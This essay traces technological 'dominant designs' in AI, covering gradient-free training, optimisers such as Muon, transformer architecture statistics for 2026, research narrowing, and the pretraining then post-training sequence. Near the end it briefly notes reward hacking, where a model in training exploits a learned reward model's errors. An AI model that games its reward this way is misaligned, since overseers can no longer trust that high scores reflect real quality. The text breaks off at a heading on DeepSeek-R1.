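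Karpathy called this a guess and did not talk about dominant designs. In the theory's terms, his view places the core at the most general level and lets everything more specific, including the transformer, change. Long survival is weak evidence for this, since nearly all cars had combustion engines for most of a century before electric cars returned. A better argument is that gradient descent needs less computation than its rivals, and that this advantage grows with the size of the network.

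### Why backpropagation is hard to beat

When a network processes a token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Backpropagation then works through the layers in reverse, using about four operations per weight, two to find how the loss depends on that weight and two to pass the slope to the layer below. Computing the whole gradient, including the forward pass, therefore takes about three times as much computation as running the network once, regardless of the network's size.

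Without backpropagation, a developer could nudge one weight, run the network again and see how the loss changed. A billion weights would take a billion runs. A cleverer method shakes all the weights at once. It draws a random sign zᵢ (plus or minus 1) for each weight, runs the network with every weight moved slightly in the direction of its sign, and runs it again with every weight moved the other way. The difference in loss, divided by the distance between the two settings and multiplied by zᵢ, gives an estimate for weight i:

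estimate = gᵢ + Σ gⱼzⱼzᵢ

Here gᵢ is the true slope, and the sum runs over every other weight j. Each of the other weights adds its own slope with a random sign. These errors cancel on average, but only over many probes, and a larger network has more of them. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, give the expected squared error of the whole estimate, relative to the squared length of the gradient, as approximately

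(d − 1)/n

for d weights and n probes.

If a developer accepts an error as large as the gradient itself, a network with a million weights needs about a million probes, or two million runs, for each training step. Backpropagation computes the gradient without this error, using as much compute as three runs. With a billion weights, probing needs two billion runs per step, while backpropagation still needs the equivalent of three. Each run of the larger network also takes a thousand times as much compute, so a step of probing takes a million times as much as before, and a step of backpropagation takes a thousand times as much. Chaubard and colleagues also describe the compute for probing as growing with the square of model size.

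Training doesn't need an accurate gradient, and even backpropagation gives a noisy one because developers compute it on a small batch of data, but taking many noisy steps that each need little compute does not remove the problem. If the loss curves equally in every direction, the best achievable progress per step shrinks by a factor of 1 + (d − 1)/n, where d is the number of weights and n is the number of probes per step. With one probe per step, a network of a billion weights makes a billionth of the progress it would make with the exact gradient. This calculation is too pessimistic, particularly for fine-tuning, because real losses curve sharply in a few directions and hardly at all in most others.

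Backpropagation also needs more memory than its rivals, because it has to keep the intermediate results of every layer until the backward pass uses them. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) puts the memory needed to train OPT-30B, a language model with 30 billion parameters, at about 600 gigabytes with Adam and 60 without backpropagation. This saving explains much of the interest in alternatives.

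This is stronger evidence that gradient descent is dominant than that it is locked in. Developers use it because it gets more learning out of each unit of computing, so a better method should be able to displace it. Chips built for matrix multiplication do little to explain the preference, because perturbation methods multiply the same matrices. The argument also has a gap, because the error formula applies only to methods that perturb all the weights and measure only the total loss. A method that gave separate parts of a network their own losses could do better.

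### From Adam to Muon

Beneath this stable principle, the optimiser has changed several times. AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter published in 2019 as a revision of Adam, updates each weight w separately:

new w = w − η m/(√v + ε) − ηλw

Here m is a running average of the weight's gradient and v is a running average of the squared gradient. Dividing by √v makes steps about the same size for weights with small gradients as for weights with large ones. The constant ε prevents division by zero, and λ sets how quickly the weights shrink.

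Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the gradients of a whole weight matrix over recent steps, then replaces the average with roughly the closest matrix that changes all directions by the same amount. It approximates this matrix with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, called Newton–Schulz iteration.

Suppose, for example, that the gradient for a 2 × 2 weight matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). On its first step, AdamW divides each entry by its own size, so all four become 1 (ignoring the learning rate and weight decay). This update doesn't change the matrix's output for the input (1, −1), because the two contributions cancel, even though the gradient in that direction was not zero. Muon's update has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which changes the output for (1, −1) as much as for (1, 1).

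Even models trained with Muon still use AdamW for some of their parameters. Usually, Muon updates the matrices inside the transformer's layers, and AdamW updates the token embeddings and all vector parameters. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) followed this arrangement. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) named one notable adopter among large models, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, which used a variant called MuonClip. Other leading open models of the time, including those from DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, had stayed with AdamW.

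Inventors of new optimisers often claimed to double the speed of training, yet few developers had switched from AdamW. To find out why, Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten rivals on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser's settings separately and measured how much more data AdamW needed to reach the same loss. Many of the claimed gains came from badly tuned baselines. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 0.1-billion-parameter model. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best rivals were 1.4 times as fast at 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, Muon averaged 66.98 on ten benchmarks and AdamW averaged 67.15. Extrapolating from their runs, they predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

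A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), weakened that prediction. It again found a gain of about 10 per cent for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. But MuonH, a version that controls the size of the weights without the usual shrinkage, gained 20 to 30 per cent, and its lead grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, MuonH finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. The researchers chose the settings for both 8-billion runs by hand, so this result is less secure than those from the smaller models.

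Other comparisons disagree by more than that. *Muon* (2025) found that Muon needed only 48 to 52 per cent of AdamW's computation, and that this advantage grew slightly with model size. But its set-up let Muon reuse AdamW's settings, and Wen and colleagues have shown that shared settings can distort a ranking. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had the lower loss in all 20 paired tests on equal data, but AdamW did better on language when the two were compared by training time. Muon's own calculations took more than half of that time. The models were small and ran on a single accelerator with reference code, whereas Wen and colleagues cite work that cut the overhead per step to under 10 per cent.

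The choice of optimiser may also matter after pretraining. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that they had pretrained with either Muon or AdamW. The Muon models did better when there was little pretraining data, but the AdamW models overtook them with enough data, and larger models needed less data per parameter for this to happen. They relate this to the gap between a model's score for the correct token and its scores for the wrong ones, relative to the spread of the wrong ones. A model with a larger relative gap can better withstand the disturbance of fine-tuning. If the result holds for large models, the optimiser's effect on post-training should be marked as firm rather than doubtful in the pleiotropy matrix.

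The best-controlled evidence therefore suggests a gain of between 10 and 30 per cent at about a billion parameters, with little evidence for larger models. Such a gain can save a lot of money in a large training run, but researchers are still searching for better optimisers. They have already proposed AdaMuon, NorMuon and other variants, and in *MONA* (2026) another successor reached a lower loss than Muon on a mixture-of-experts model with a billion parameters. This looks like a technology cycle at the level of the optimiser, with a long period of AdamW followed by renewed variation, although none of these researchers describe it that way.

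These optimisers have all used the gradient that backpropagation computes. The gradient acts as an interface, so developers can replace the rule that uses it without changing the calculation that produces it.

### Training without gradients

Neural networks would not have to disappear if backpropagation did. Evolution strategies keep the network and find its weights by trial and error. At each step, the algorithm makes N copies of the model and adds different random noise to the weights of each. It scores every copy on a task, and then moves the original weights towards the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly:

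new θ = θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Rₙεₙ

Here θ stands for all the weights, εₙ is the noise given to copy n, Rₙ is its score relative to the other copies, and α is the step size.

Until recently, researchers used evolution strategies on networks with at most a few million weights, often with 10,000 copies or more. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to all the weights of seven pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 copies. The task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. They compared the results with two standard forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO, which they tuned separately for each model, while they kept the evolution strategy's settings the same throughout.

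| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

These results are surprising given the error formula. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the squared error should be more than 200 million times as large as the squared gradient. One possible explanation is that a pretrained model has already learned most of what the task requires, so only a few directions of change affect its score, and random movement in the others does little harm to it. That movement could still damage other abilities, and *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that models do lose earlier abilities under this kind of training.

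Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made the method about a hundred times faster for training models with a billion parameters. Giving each copy its own full-size noise means moving very large matrices in and out of memory. Their algorithm, EGGROLL, builds the noise for each matrix from two thin matrices, so the copies can share the main calculation and each add a small correction. The researchers used it to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter version of RWKV, a recurrent model, on 32 processors for 12 hours. The model's accuracy rose from 13 to 30 per cent on one set of competition mathematics problems and from 7 to 33 per cent on another, but only from 11 to 13 per cent on a third. On Qwen transformers, EGGROLL did about as well as GRPO, so the large advantage on Countdown may not be typical.

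Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that such simple noise adds only 0.098 per cent to the variance of the estimates for a matrix 4,096 numbers wide. The ordinary variance is the larger problem, since a single square matrix of that width has almost 17 million weights. They also halved the number of runs per direction by comparing each copy with the average of the others instead of with its mirror image. In fourteen fine-tuning tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, the new version did significantly better than EGGROLL in eleven and significantly worse in none.

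These studies all began with models pretrained with backpropagation. Pretraining from random weights is a harder test, and the results are on a much smaller scale. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a six-layer recurrent network to predict text character by character. All its weights were 8-bit integers, and its only activation function was the clipping of numbers that grew too large, so ordinary backpropagation would have been difficult to use. With about a million copies, the network reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained with backpropagation.

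But it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The transformer also used plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, and both training runs used only 16 sequences of text per step. Sarkar and colleagues present the result as evidence that more computation can make up for limited data, and it is better evidence for that than for replacing backpropagation in general.

If backpropagation is replaced, the model's architecture and loss may have to change too, as the sharding study by Chaubard and colleagues shows. They divided a model of 8.44 million parameters into two experts and trained each on its own share of the text with its own loss, so that noise in one no longer affected the other. After about 150 GPU-hours, the loss was 1.76 nats per byte (lower is better). Undivided models that used the same kind of probes reached 2.00 to 2.11, and their version of EGGROLL reached 2.21. In a separate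 test with four experts, independent losses cut the variance by a factor of 4.02, very close to the predicted 4.

As a tradeoff, the experts could not learn shared representations. Chaubard and colleagues also used an older recurrent design, the LSTM, instead of transformers, because with transformers each expert would have needed memory for its own keys and values. Changing the training method led them to change the architecture, the division of the data and the loss, as Murmann and Frenken would expect when a core component changes.

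Chaubard and colleagues mention one larger attempt, in which Allaire and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 Small without backpropagation in 2026. GPT-2 Small has roughly 124 million parameters, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion. So evolution strategies are a serious alternative to backpropagation for fine-tuning in research, but for pretraining they have been tried only on small models. Wen and colleagues note that pretraining made up over 95 per cent of the training cost of DeepSeek V3. Developers of such a model could drop gradients from all of post-training and still do most of their training by backpropagation.

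The evidence is therefore stronger for neural networks than for gradient descent. Every rival to gradient descent described here still trains a neural network, so if one succeeded, neural networks, the more general level, would remain in place. But if neural networks were replaced, as some challengers of the whole approach would prefer, gradient descent would also be used much less.

### Concentration of research around deep learning

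A dominant design should also affect what researchers study. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) looked for this effect. They are among the few writers to apply ideas about dominant designs and lock-in directly to AI, citing Abernathy, Utterback, David and Arthur. They were concerned that deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, might crowd out alternatives before anyone knew the full extent of its drawbacks.

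They collected 1.84 million papers posted on a large preprint server up to August 2020 and picked out those on AI by subject category and vocabulary. They then used an algorithm to sort the words in the abstracts into more than 500 topics. They measured diversity in three ways: how evenly papers were spread over topics, how different the topics were from one another, and a combination of the two. On the first and third measures, diversity rose sharply after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. The second measure mostly levelled off earlier. The pattern broadly held when they changed the definition of an AI paper, used another topic algorithm, or took the same number of papers from each year.

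In random samples of 1,000 papers, those involving a company were less diverse on every measure than those from other institutions. Companies worked more on areas such as language, computer vision and hardware for deep learning, and less on health or methods outside deep learning. Their papers received 26.5 citations on average, against 13.6 for the rest, and the gap remained after Klinger and colleagues controlled for topic and year. Some leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford, also had narrow research profiles.

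This is indirect evidence about neural networks. The topics mix methods with applications, and diversity rose while deep learning was spreading, partly because researchers were trying it on new problems. A flat line after 2017 therefore does not show what share of papers used neural networks. The relative decline of topics linked to symbolic methods is more direct evidence. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that their relative measures may hide growth in the absolute range of ideas. They studied whether deep learning had gained momentum and whether diversity had fallen, but left open whether people would later regret the choice of deep learning. Their results are therefore evidence about concentration, not about whether a better design had failed to spread.

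The data end more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so they miss the period when language models came to dominate the field. The optimiser and evolution-strategy papers of 2025 and 2026 show that alternatives still attract serious work, though most of them measure their methods against AdamW or backpropagation. Neglected approaches can also recover. Klinger and colleagues quote an interview with Joshua Tenenbaum, who works on other approaches. He says backpropagation "was cool math that didn't really accomplish anything" for decades, and he takes hope from that history.

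### Whether the level is too general to matter

A sceptic can reply that this claim is so broad that it could hardly turn out false. LeCun's digit reader and a current language model are both neural networks trained with gradient descent. Someone who made Karpathy's bet in 2015 would have won it by 2025 without foreseeing the transformer or chatbots. Murmann and Frenken's warning about overly coarse descriptions applies here.

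For neural networks, the strength of this objection depends on which systems one compares. If the class consists of neural networks, every member is one by definition. The neural network would then be an operational principle, like Cayley's fixed wing, and could not be the dominant design within the class. But one can also compare all systems that translate text, recognise images or answer questions, however they work. In that class neural networks had competitors, including the hand-written rules of expert systems in the 1980s. Karpathy remembers neural networks as "a niche little subject" when he began working on them. Their later success was therefore a substantive change, even if saying that it will continue predicts little about the next system.

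The objection is weaker against gradient descent. People can name and test rival methods for training neural networks. Gradient descent also limits what developers can build, as the integer model of Sarkar and colleagues illustrates. And the claim that it is fixed would be clearly refuted if a developer pretrained a competitive large language model without backpropagation at a similar cost.

That test works only if people agree on the wording in advance. Sarkar and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the average update of an evolution strategy approaches the true gradient as the noise becomes small enough for the size of the network. If such methods replaced backpropagation, a defender of the general view could say that gradient descent had survived and only the way of estimating the gradient had changed. A forecast that developers will still compute gradients by backpropagation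 rules out that defence, and it is the version that the cost argument supports.

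## The view that the transformer is fixed

Predicting that the transformer will last is riskier than predicting that neural networks will, because developers already have working alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba and RWKV. The main argument that it will last is that nearly every leading language model with a published design has been a transformer, and that engineers have spent years improving its parts while mostly keeping the same overall arrangement.

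Pathway's *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026) announced a debate on 5 May in which Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's inventors, would defend the architecture against three developers of rival designs. One of the three, Llion Jones of Sakana AI, also helped invent the transformer. Applause was to decide the winner, and Pathway itself develops a rival architecture, so the event could not settle much about engineering.

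The notes to Unsupervised Learning's podcast interview *AI Research Legend's Honest Assessment of Where We Are* describe a more guarded position. Kaiser believes the current approach has taken AI a long way, but he is unsure whether transformers can generalise as people do. This position doesn't commit him to the view that transformers will last. He uses OpenAI's coding tool Codex every day and, by his own estimate, it makes his research ten times as productive. That gain comes from a finished product that owes much to its post-training and software tools. It shows how useful a rival to the transformer would have to be, but not whether one built with the same effort would do worse.

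Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, compared the structure of DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 with that of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and remarked on how similar they still were (Raschka, 2025). He called the changes to several parts "minor refinements" but left open whether anything groundbreaking had happened. He was firmer in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, where he said that nothing had replaced the autoregressive transformer, which writes one token at a time, as the state of the art. He saw alternatives emerging mainly at "the cheaper end". Neither he nor Kaiser speaks of dominant designs.

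In the same conversation, Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the research institute AI2, described progress that leaves the architecture unchanged. For example, storing numbers less precisely can raise training speed from about 10,000 to 13,000 tokens per second per chip. Abernathy and Utterback would expect such process improvements once the product's design has settled.

### From GPT-2 to the models of 2026

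Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* has fact sheets on 93 language models released between 27 January and 23 November 2026, nearly all with published weights. The last column of the table comes from a hand count of these sheets. Raschka chose the models, and some are fine-tuned versions of others on the list, so the counts show which designs developers publish, not how much people use them.

| Part | GPT-2 (2019) | Later choice | Main reason for the change | Models of 2026 |
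|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | A learned vector for each position | Rotary positions (introduced 2021) | Attention depends on the distance between tokens | Still the usual choice, but at least 21 of 93 leave out positions in some or all attention layers |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm before each block | RMSNorm (introduced 2019) | Simpler, with fewer parameters | Most use RMSNorm, but its placement varies |
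| Activation function | GELU | SwiGLU (introduced 2020) | Better quality for the same number of parameters | Most, with a few exceptions |
| Keys and values | A separate set for every head | Grouped-query attention (introduced 2023) | Less memory when generating text | 62 of 93 |
| Keys and values | A separate set for every head | Latent attention and close relatives (introduced 2024) | Less memory, by compression | 28 of 93 |
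| Feed-forward block | One network in each layer | Mixture of experts (widespread from 2025) | More parameters for the same computation | 71 of 93 |

GPT-2 learned a vector for each of 1,024 positions and added it to the token's own vector. Rotary encoding instead rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0), and each position adds 30 degrees. At positions 5 and 3 they point 60 degrees apart, so their product is cos 60°, or 0.5. At positions 105 and 103 the product is also 0.5, because the distance between them is the same. Some newer models use rotary encoding only in layers that attend to nearby tokens and no position encoding in layers that attend to the whole text. Others, such as Kimi K3, have no position encoding in any attention layer. They can still follow word order because their recurrent layers process the tokens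 in order.

Developers have changed where they place normalisation more than which kind they use. GPT-2 popularised normalising the input to each block, and a 2020 study by Xiong and colleagues found that this gives better-behaved gradients at the start of training. The Allen Institute's OLMo 2 went back to normalising after each block, but inside the residual connection, and Google's Gemma 3 normalises both before and after. At least 29 of the 93 models also normalise queries and keys before comparing them, which helps keep training stable. OLMo 2's developers reported that this step and the new placement together made training more stable, but Raschka points out that their test doesn't show how much each contributed.

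SwiGLU adds a second branch to the feed-forward block, which scales the first one up or down:

FFN(x) = W₂(swish(W₁x) ⊙ W₃x)

Here swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The block now has three matrices instead of two, so designers often make each a third narrower to keep the total number of parameters the same. Developers still try other functions. Small Gemma 4 models use GELU, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano 4B replaces negative numbers with zero and squares the rest.

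Attention changed mainly to reduce the memory taken up by stored keys and values, which heads share in grouped-query attention. IBM's Granite 4.1 has 30 billion parameters, 64 layers, 32 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values, each 128 numbers long. At two bytes per number, each token takes up

2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or 256 KiB

where the first 2 covers keys and values. A full context of 131,072 tokens needs 32 GiB. If every query head had its own set, as in GPT-2, it would need 128 GiB.

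Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, stores a compressed version of the keys and values and expands it when needed. Kimi K2.5 uses it and needs 68.6 KiB per token, although it has over thirty times as many parameters as Granite. In DeepSeek's tests, latent attention did slightly better than the original design and grouped-query attention did worse. In the earlier tests behind grouped-query attention and Llama 2, grouped-query attention was about as good as the original. Of the 93 models, 90 use either latent or grouped-query attention, and none of the other three is listed as using GPT-2's arrangement.

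A mixture of experts lets a model have more parameters without a proportional increase in the computation for each token. DeepSeek V3 has 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, plus one that is always active, and its router selects eight of the 256 for each token. The model therefore uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. Kimi K3, from July 2026, selects 16 of 896 experts and uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters.

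Most of these are modular innovations in Henderson and Clark's sense, because they put a new part into an old arrangement. The models still pass a residual stream through attention and feed-forward blocks, as GPT-2 did. A few run the two side by side or reuse the same layers several times, and some have begun to alter the residual connection. The record shows which choices spread, but it is weaker evidence of which ones made models better because, as Raschka warns, data, training methods and settings also differ between models, and developers often document them poorly.

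### The four-year test

Anderson and Tushman required a dominant design to hold more than half of new sales for at least four years. Open-weight models have no suitable sales figures, so the nearest substitute is the share of new releases. That share depends on what counts as a transformer. All 93 models of 2026 use attention in at least some layers. If hybrid models do not count, the share falls to 65 of 93, or 70 per cent, which is still more than half. Hybrids made up 7 of 32 models up to April, 14 of 32 from May to August, and 7 of 29 from September, so their share did not rise steadily during the year.

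Pathway's announcement cited a *Wall Street Journal* prediction that designs beyond the transformer would dominate AI in 2026. By late November, Raschka's gallery listed no 2026 model without attention. That would be uninformative if the gallery accepted only transformers, but *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) records the addition of xLSTM 7B, an earlier recurrent model without attention. Raschka's remark about the cheaper end has held up less well, since Kimi K3 is a hybrid and no model on the 2026 list is larger.

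The test also has to reach back to late 2022. Fishman and Hancox-Li reported in *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) that transformers were the top models for most language tasks. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach cites a later survey by Fichtl and colleagues that found no other design among the top ten models on any major benchmark. Leaderboards rank models by quality and do not count releases, and nobody has combined these findings into a yearly series. Even so, it would be surprising if transformers had fallen below half of new language models at any point in those years.

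More detailed descriptions of the transformer do not pass the test of four years' dominance. Grouped-query attention dates from 2023, so it cannot pass before 2027. Mixtures of experts became common only in 2025, so they could not qualify until about 2029. Rotary positions, RMSNorm and SwiGLU are old enough, but the fact sheets don't mention them consistently enough to calculate a share. The transformer can therefore be dominant while several of its parts are still too new to qualify, as Murmann and Frenken's theory allows.

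OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full designs of their strongest models. The T in GPT stands for "transformer", but a company could replace most of its attention layers without changing the product's name or telling anyone. This matters a great deal if one measures use instead of releases. If open models account for 30 per cent of use, and 70 per cent of that goes to transformers that are not hybrids, then such transformers account for at least 21 per cent of all use and, depending on the closed models, as much as 91 per cent. Kaiser worked on GPT-4 and GPT-5 at OpenAI and still treats the transformer as the design to beat, which is some evidence about one company but not enough to estimate the transformer's share of all use.

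### From translation to images, sound and proteins

The original transformer translated text, using an encoder to read the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation. GPT-2 kept only the decoder and used it to continue any text. Transformers can also process other kinds of data, because attention works on lists of vectors whether or not they represent words. For example, a developer can cut an image of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 16 by 16. This gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, and a learned matrix turns the numbers in each patch into a vector, just as a language model turns each token into one. Audio can be cut into short slices of time, and a protein is already a chain of amino acids.

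By 2022, according to Fishman and Hancox-Li, transformers held the top five places on the largest image classification benchmark and led in speech recognition. AlphaFold used one to predict protein structure. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe this as a second wave of unification. In the first, around 2015, deep learning pushed other methods to the margins of vision and language research. Transformers then displaced the convolutional networks that had dominated vision and the recurrent networks that had dominated language.

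Wide use raises the token mixer's pleiotropy when a single model does several jobs. In the matrix for a text model, the token mixer clearly affected quality, recall and serving cost. A model that also handles images and audio has to maintain all three for each kind of data, so the number of affected properties could rise from three to nine. Google's Gemma 4 12B, released in June 2026, is close to this case, since it feeds image, audio and video data directly into its text decoder without a separate encoder for each. A replacement mixer would have to work well for images as well as text. The nine properties are not independent, though, because a mixer that saves memory on long texts would probably also save it on long videos.

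Separate products do not add to the count in this way. A laboratory that predicts protein structures can stop using attention without affecting anyone's chatbot. The products do share knowledge and tools. Fishman and Hancox-Li accept that this sharing is a benefit, because vision researchers can now read papers on language and borrow their techniques. It also makes the transformer more attractive to each new user, which is how increasing returns begin.

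### Path dependence or merit

Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that machine learning is extremely path-dependent. Companies and researchers have put enormous effort into software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, and into the skill and intuition needed to make neural networks work. Anyone who tries another approach has worse tools, fewer ideas to borrow and less chance of a rewarding result. Each time the field builds on what it knows, doing so again becomes easier and exploring alternatives becomes harder by comparison. They also consider the field's direction partly arbitrary, because it depended on flawed benchmarks and on which methods suited the available hardware.

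Fishman and Hancox-Li's best example for the transformer comes from vision. Transformers beat ResNets, an older family of convolutional networks, on image tasks, but some of the improvement came from engineering advances other than attention. When researchers built some of these advances into ResNets, they became competitive with transformers on large image datasets. Fishman and Hancox-Li also cite work on metric learning, the task of learning to measure similarity, where a decade of reported progress largely disappeared once researchers accounted for growing computing budgets.

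They call the resulting costs epistemic, meaning they affect what people can know. Scientists often check a result by reaching it with different methods. Suppose two methods each give a wrong answer one time in ten. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only one time in a hundred, so agreement is reassuring. If both are transformers with the same weakness, they could be wrong together as often as one time in ten. Researchers may also be tempted to skip experts in a particular field, because a general model seems to need no special design. A model that combines several kinds of data may also be harder to understand than the specialised models it replaced.

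Much of this argument applies at a higher level than the transformer. PyTorch trains Mamba as readily as it trains a transformer, and when they develop an example of an approach held back by poor tools, they choose a Bayesian method that competes with neural networks in general. The switching costs they describe therefore protect neural networks and backpropagation more than they protect attention. They also thought it possible, or even likely, that a later method would be the one to unify AI. They worried about any single approach becoming dominant, but did not predict that the current one would last.

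One reply is that the transformer became dominant on merit. When it was introduced, recurrent and convolutional networks had the established users, the tuned code and the larger literature, but it overcame those advantages in both language and vision within a few years. One technical reason is that an ordinary recurrent network has to read 1,000 tokens in 1,000 successive steps, whereas a transformer in training can process all the positions in a layer at once. Attention also connects distant words directly, without passing information through the words in between.

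This answers the charge that the transformer won by accident, but it does not show that the transformer is still the best design. Mamba and similar models can also be trained in parallel, so they lack the main weakness of the recurrent networks that the transformer replaced. Processing many positions at once is valuable because modern chips do many calculations at once, so the transformer might not have won on other hardware. Its success could therefore reflect both merit and path dependence, if it is the best design for current conditions and those conditions partly result from earlier choices.

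The ResNet case doesn't prove lock-in either, because the two designs were about equally accurate, so researchers could choose the one their colleagues knew and lose little accuracy. A test for lock-in needs separate estimates of what a rival would gain and what switching would cost. Suppose a developer spends $500 million a year on training and running models, and a rival design would save 10 per cent of that, or $100 million over two years. If switching costs $30 million and the developer stays with the transformer anyway, the promised saving is probably not real, or the managers have made a mistake. If switching costs $300 million, staying is sensible, and the developer is locked in.

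Estimating the gain requires comparing designs at several sizes, with equal data, computation and tuning. Tuning matters most, since a design refined by thousands of engineers will usually beat one just built by a small team. Wen and colleagues' work on optimisers showed that much of a new method's claimed advantage can vanish when the older method is tuned properly. Uneven tuning can also favour an established design. The comparison should also cover post-training and serving, because a design with lower pretraining loss may lose its advantage at those stages.

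The difficulty of switching is easier to observe, at least for the token mixer. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash, which uses a recurrent mixer instead of attention in 34 of its 45 main layers. Its larger GLM-5.4, released in November, uses attention throughout. Raschka notes that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, deliberately kept such mixers out of its M2.5 model. Developers who can switch in either direction between releases do not seem tightly bound to attention in most of their layers. But none of these models dropped attention entirely, so they are much weaker evidence of how hard it would be to abandon the transformer altogether, along with any chips built only to run it.

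## The view that the training sequence is fixed

Developers who gave up attention still had their models learn broadly from data first and then shaped them for use. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and RWKV models that had already learned to predict text. Sarkar and colleagues also replaced gradients with an evolution strategy in the second stage, but they too began with a pretrained RWKV model. Because developers keep this training sequence even when they change the network, it may be the most durable design in AI. Many researchers call the sequence standard, but they do not discuss it as a dominant design.

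The best argument for the order is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on chess, writing each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81. A model that picked tokens at random would write a given move about once in 43 million (81⁴) attempts. For a puzzle that takes three correct moves, the chance is about 1 in 8 × 10²², so the model would never have a first success to learn from. A model trained on human games finds the right moves often enough for rewards to help. Ordinary language models have vocabularies more than a thousand times larger, and Shen and colleagues consider it impractical so far to train them from experience alone.

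Cost favours the same order. Pretraining is expensive, but a developer can do it once and then post-train the result many times.

### How the sequence formed

Language researchers once trained a separate model for each task, using examples that people had labelled. In 2018 several groups showed that a model did better if it first learned from unlabelled text. OpenAI's GPT learned to predict the next word in several thousand books, and Google's BERT learned to fill in hidden words. Both groups then fine-tuned their model on labelled examples for each task. GPT and BERT were transformers, but this training sequence did not depend on the transformer even at the start. Earlier that year, Howard and Ruder had used the same sequence with an LSTM in a system called ULMFiT.

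In 2020 OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights, which briefly made the second half look optional. But GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI created InstructGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written, trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted scores. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The second half now turned a model into a general assistant instead of adapting it to one task.

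Researchers soon began replacing parts of this method. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. A larger change came from training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces it to two projects of 2024, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3, the second of which Nathan Lambert led. The version that DeepSeek made famous works as follows:

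1. The developer collects problems with known answers, or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, including its reasoning.
3. A program gives each answer a reward r, typically 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is not.
4. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of its group to get an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

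5. Gradient descent makes every token in answers with a positive advantage more likely and every token in the others less likely. One limit stops any update from changing these probabilities too much, and a penalty keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

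The checker tests only the result, so nobody has to write example reasoning or grade the steps. InstructGPT's reward model was a neural network, and a model in training can learn to exploit such a network's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. A rule that compares numbers is harder to exploit, but no such rule exists for judging whether an essay is good.

### DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero

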